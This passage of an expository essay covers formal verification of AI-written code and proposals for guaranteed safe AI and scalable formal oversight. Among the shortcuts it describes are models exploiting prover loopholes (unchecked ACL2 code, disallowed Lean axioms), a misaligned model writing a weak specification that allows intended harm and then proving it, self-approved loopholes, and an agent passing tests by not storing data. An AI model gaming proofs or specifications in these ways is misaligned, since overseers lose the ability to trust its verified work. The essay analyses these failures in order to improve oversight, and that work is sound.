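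Those flawed references also show that people are a poor gold standard. Of the 80 errors, 48 were slips in writing Lean, such as "and" where the author meant "if ... then". Experts make such mistakes in real systems too. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not forbid carrying out the same request twice. Other researchers switched off the code that prevented this, and the system still passed its proof.

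### Specifications that are too loose

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 13,716 generated files for 762 Rust tasks. Each file contained a program, a specification and a proof. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3 percent went unflagged in three further tests. These tests checked for specifications that rule nothing out, tried sample inputs and outputs, and used Verus to try to prove the specification equivalent to a reference. One function, for example, should return the shortest list in a collection. Its specification required the right length but did not require the list to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would allow the answer [9]. A `maxArray` specification has the same gap if it does not require the result to be in the array.

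The 42.3 percent figure overstates the problem. In 84.1 percent of the cases flagged by the comparison with the reference, Verus had failed to prove that the new specification allows everything the reference allows. Some of these specifications may be stricter than the reference, which would let no extra wrong programs through. Verus may also have missed proofs that exist. The researchers found probable defects in 36 of the 61 suspicious references they reviewed. The sample inputs and outputs, which rejected 23.6 percent of the accepted files, probably give a better estimate of the real error rate, though their answers also depend on the references.

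VerusEval shows in which direction a specification differs from the reference, which gives a developer more information than Clover's pass or fail result. Clover's advantage is that it doesn't require a reference.

DafnyCert, by Silva and colleagues, needs no reference either. It tests whether a specification allows exactly one result for each valid input, as Clover requires of its annotations. Clover tests this with its annotations-to-code check, in which a model may guess whatever the annotations leave out. DafnyCert instead produces evidence that anyone can recheck. To show that a specification is strong, it sets up two calls to the function with equal inputs, and Dafny must prove from the specification alone that the results are equal. To show that a specification is weak, it makes small changes to the code until it finds a version that still passes verification but gives a different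 result on some input.

One function in their data is meant to count the rungs that must be added to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a version that always returns 0 also passes verification. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original function returns 462. VeriEquivBench, the benchmark the function came from, had labelled the specification strong.

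DafnyCert provides such evidence for 3,910 Dafny functions, 91.3 percent of them automatically, and this evidence contradicted 16.3 percent of the benchmarks' existing labels. In the smaller benchmark, where people had assigned the labels, 19 of the 20 errors were weak specifications labeled strong. DafnyCert would therefore be a clear improvement on Clover's annotations-to-code check. It would also certify the leap-year specification as strong, since that specification gives exactly one answer for 1900.

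None of these studies counts errors shared by the docstring, annotations and code, so none refutes the claim that such errors are rare. The claim is plausible for short functions with a precise and correct description. It is much less safe to assume for harder problems, where even the best model in *Verus-SpecGym* got more than a fifth of its specifications wrong. Even if shared errors are rare, that doesn't help when the user's own description is mistaken.

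### Sloppy formal code

Some proof engineers object more broadly that formal code can be as sloppy as any other code. A careless definition can make a theorem trivial, for instance by assuming that a program always finishes when the theorem was supposed to prove that it does. A model that can't verify a complicated program may write a simpler version and prove that correct, leaving out the complicated parts that contained the bugs. A proof may also not cover errors in the compiler or the chip.

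The proof tools also have weaknesses, because their designers mostly assumed honest users. ACL2, a long-established prover, has a setting that lets users load unchecked code, which they can use to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. Lean can run arbitrary code while it processes a file. A model whose training rewards accepted proofs might learn to exploit these weaknesses. Models already take some shortcuts. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, one system solved all 100 tasks under the benchmark's rules, but only 88 under a stricter count that excluded proofs using disallowed axioms (statements assumed without proof).

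Most of these problems have known remedies. A person can write the main theorem, and a small separate checker can recheck the finished proof and list its axioms. DafnyCert's validator rejects evidence that someone has tampered with or that relies on unsound constructs. Dafny and Verus work on the program itself, which makes it less likely that a proof covers only a simplified copy. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so they don't have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust Rocq and their model of the hardware, and they found a bug in the published processor description they based that model on.

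A careless definition is harder to deal with because a checker accepts it as readily as a good one. Ordinary testing helps. Developers can run the formal version and the original program on the same inputs and compare the results, or check a specification against known answers, as Agarwal's team did.

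## How the argument relates to guaranteed safe AI and to human oversight

Sun and her co-authors want proofs so that people can rely on AI-written code. Some AI safety researchers want proofs for a much larger purpose, to keep AI under control even if it becomes more intelligent than people. The Clover paper makes no claim about that larger purpose. But the two projects share methods and some people, and both depend on getting the specification right.

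### Proof as a means of control

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, take the boldest position. Their paper *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at almost any intellectual task. They argue that the only way to guarantee control over AGI is to build it so that it provably meets requirements people have set. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do something provably impossible.

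Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Chips and operating systems would not run powerful programs without a valid proof. Checking a proof takes little computation, and the result doesn't depend on whether the AI that wrote it is trustworthy. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the finished programs to be mostly ordinary code, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small example in which his group took a neural network that had learned to add numbers, automatically extracted Python code from it, and proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly.

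Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that carries a quantitative safety guarantee, produced from three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. It must cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification.
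- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. It should reflect society's view of tolerable risk, ideally after public deliberation.
- A **verifier** shows that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a limit with more computation.

They argue that tests alone cannot give this kind of assurance, since a system might recognise a test and behave differently in use. They recommend their approach as part of a portfolio that includes testing, and they accept that other methods might also produce quantitative guarantees.

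Clark Barrett, Sun's adviser, was a contributing author of the 2024 paper, and Tegmark and Omohundro were among its core authors. Sun wrote DafnyBench with Tegmark and others, but she is not an author of either position paper, and the 2024 paper does not cite Clover.

The groups also disagree about who should write specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write them, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. Sun and her co-authors want a model to write them. Dalrymple and colleagues fall somewhere in between, as they expect AI systems to suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ.

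### Where Clover fits

The 2024 paper doesn't discuss Clover, but one can match Clover's parts to the three components. The preconditions serve as the world model, because they state what the program may assume about its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues also list preconditions as part of the world model in an example about code. The postconditions, which make up the rest of the annotations, are the safety specification, and Dafny is the verifier.

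The precondition of `maxArray` is a very thin world model. It requires a non-empty array but doesn't cover how anyone uses the answer. If the array holds drug doses and a nurse gives a patient the largest one, the proof is still valid. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without a fuller world model, one can verify only how a program's outputs relate to its inputs, not what happens as a result.

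They also rank each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Their scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of people judges safety by intuition |
| 2 | A text in natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of limited properties |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks define some human concepts |
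| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context |

Clover compares the annotations with the docstring and uses a language model to interpret the docstring, which puts this step at level 2. The annotations would resemble level 5 if a model wrote them and a person audited them, but Clover is meant to spare people the auditing.

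The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. The lowest levels cover ordinary tests, and the middle ones cover automated searches for inputs that cause failures. Level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and a proof that the probability is zero counts as one. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof themselves. Dafny's proof belongs at level 9, well within the range that Dalrymple and colleagues consider strong. They think level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check such a proof. Dafny and its SMT solver are far larger, so a Clover user has to trust more software.

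Four of Clover's other five checks rank lower; the exception is Dafny's comparison of the annotations. Running two programs on five fixed inputs is at best a level 2 test, and so is asking GPT-4 whether two descriptions agree. Clover as a whole would therefore not count as guaranteed safe AI. It can prove that code meets its annotations, but its evidence that the annotations match the user's intent comes from experiments, and its theorem covers only one check.

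### Why software is the favourable case

Two of the eight examples in the 2024 paper are about rewriting software. In the first, a language model translates a program from one language to another, such as C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of specified kinds of security flaw. The world model consists of the preconditions and a threat model, which sets out what an attacker can and cannot do. Most questions about intent can be settled by checking the old program, because the new one has to do the same thing.

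In the other, more ambitious example, an AI agent replaces old, buggy code with a verified version. To do this, it has to infer what the old code was meant to do and work out a specification with the people who depend on it. If an old payroll program rounds every payment down, for example, the code alone won't show whether that is company policy or a bug. Clover has the same problem of determining intent, but it relies on a docstring, while this agent would consult people.

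Software is still much easier to verify than most things. A programming language has exact rules for what each instruction does, so tools can build a mathematical model of a program automatically. Some important requirements are also easy to state, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody should be able to get into a computer without valid credentials.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Security properties suit this kind of work because many of them apply to almost any program. For example, nobody needs to consult a library's users to know that it shouldn't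 read memory it isn't permitted to access.

Barrett has since moved in the same direction. *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (Fonseca) names him as a key person at &Truth, which plans to prove AI-generated software correct in Lean. The company announced $70 million in seed funding in October 2026 (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*).

But verified software still runs on physical machines, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, for instance, a program reads one row of memory so rapidly that bits flip in the next row. A proof about the program alone doesn't rule this out.

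### Objections about the physical world

The 2024 paper also applies its framework to self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and the climate. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that proofs can cover such cases. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the most serious AI threats involve people, living things and machines that nobody can model precisely.

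One of his examples is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 percent of the risk.

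Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body to start from. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but sees much less evidence that it will soon solve these modelling and measurement problems.

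A commenter on Dickson's essay called this a straw man, because the 2024 paper proposes DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Software could largely meet that much narrower goal by checking each order against a list of forbidden sequences. But the paper also describes an AI system that would verify whether the risk of harm from any given sequence is below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong only against this broader proposal.

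Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the general worry that the world is too complex to model. They say a world model should include its own uncertainty, and they give a simple formula for doing so. If a proof covers *n* steps and the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. When *ε* is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000. The formula makes the uncertainty explicit, but it also supports Dickson's point that guarantees about the physical world are really estimates, because someone has to justify the value of *ε*, which a proof can't do.

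Because human behaviour is especially hard to predict, they suggest allowing for a set of actions people might take and proving that the system is safe for all of them. If the set is very wide, the system may be unable to do anything useful. For example, a car that must be safe whatever a pedestrian does might have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only whether one plan will work, while a verifier has to account for every way the system could cause harm. The attacker's model could also be a neural network that nobody understands, which would be no use for an audit.

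Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. But, as Dickson objects, a proof can add only limited confidence when most of the risk lies in the assumptions. He does think developers should keep using proofs about code for software that runs power plants and water systems. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) similarly likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

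### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme to test these ideas at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, set it up. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

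In November 2025, ARIA explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning for the programme because general AI models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

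Nora Ammann, who also worked on the 2024 paper, has since become programme director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann writes that another reason for the change was that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

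As of early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system. ARIA reviews proposals quarterly but has not announced the next dates.

This brings the programme much closer to Sun's work on code and the uses of verification that Dickson endorses. ARIA does not say it changed course because physical systems proved too hard to model, and it still plans to extend its methods to areas such as energy and medical devices. But Ammann treats one of Dickson's objections as an open problem. He asked how anyone could know that a proof about a machine describes the actual machine in front of them, and she writes that people who rely on a proof need good reason to believe it concerns the system in question.

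### Reviewing specifications instead of code

Scalable oversight refers to ways of supervising AI work that is too large or difficult for people to check directly. Formal verification is attractive for this because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and the person who checks it doesn't have to trust its author. Nobody has to read the xv6 proof, for example. People could leave the code and the proof to machines and review the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues add that regulators and the public could examine specifications too.

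*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, a post from early 2026, turns this into a research agenda. It starts from the possibility that useful AI models will be misaligned, pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. A formal audit would still work, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on the model's aims. The post also calls specification "exceedingly difficult, even for experts", and treats better specification tools as a condition for the rest of the agenda. One commenter replied that tools will only move the difficulty elsewhere, because a machine can't tell from a specification alone whether it describes the right thing. The author agreed.

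How much reading this saves depends on the program. The annotations of `maxArray` take three lines and the working code about five, so a reviewer saves little. A reviewer saves much more when a long program has a short specification. Lorica (2026) describes one such program in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*. It is lean-zip, a data compression program in Lean, whose developers proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. A reviewer can understand that requirement without knowing how compression works.

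Short specifications can still mislead people, as when experts labelled weak ones as strong. Reviewers need more than the formula, such as the concrete examples that helped TiCoder's users. Ammann wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can supervise many AI agents. She argues that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

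That is a serious problem if the model also writes the specification. A misaligned model can't get a false statement past a sound proof checker, but it can write a specification that permits the harm it intends and then give a valid proof. Dalrymple points out that proofs are harder to game than tests in training, because a proof has to cover every case. A model could still learn to write weaker specifications unless its training penalises them.

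Clover's other checks may not help if the same model runs them, because it could repeat its own misreading or, if misaligned, approve its own loophole. Using a different model as the checker would help, though two models trained on similar text may share some mistakes. For code that matters, a person should at least write the description and review what the annotations allow.

Reviewers also have to notice what a specification leaves out. Lorica describes an AI agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test. A proof would have had the same gap if the specification had left out storage. Even lean-zip's property would hold for a program that never made a file smaller.

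Security needs are especially easy to leave out of a specification. Suppose a program checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. It always gives the right answer, so it meets an ordinary functional specification. But an attacker who measures how long each check takes can work out the password character by character. The code translation example in the 2024 paper calls for a threat model for this reason, and Clover has none. Even with a threat model, the proof would cover this attack only if someone had included timing.
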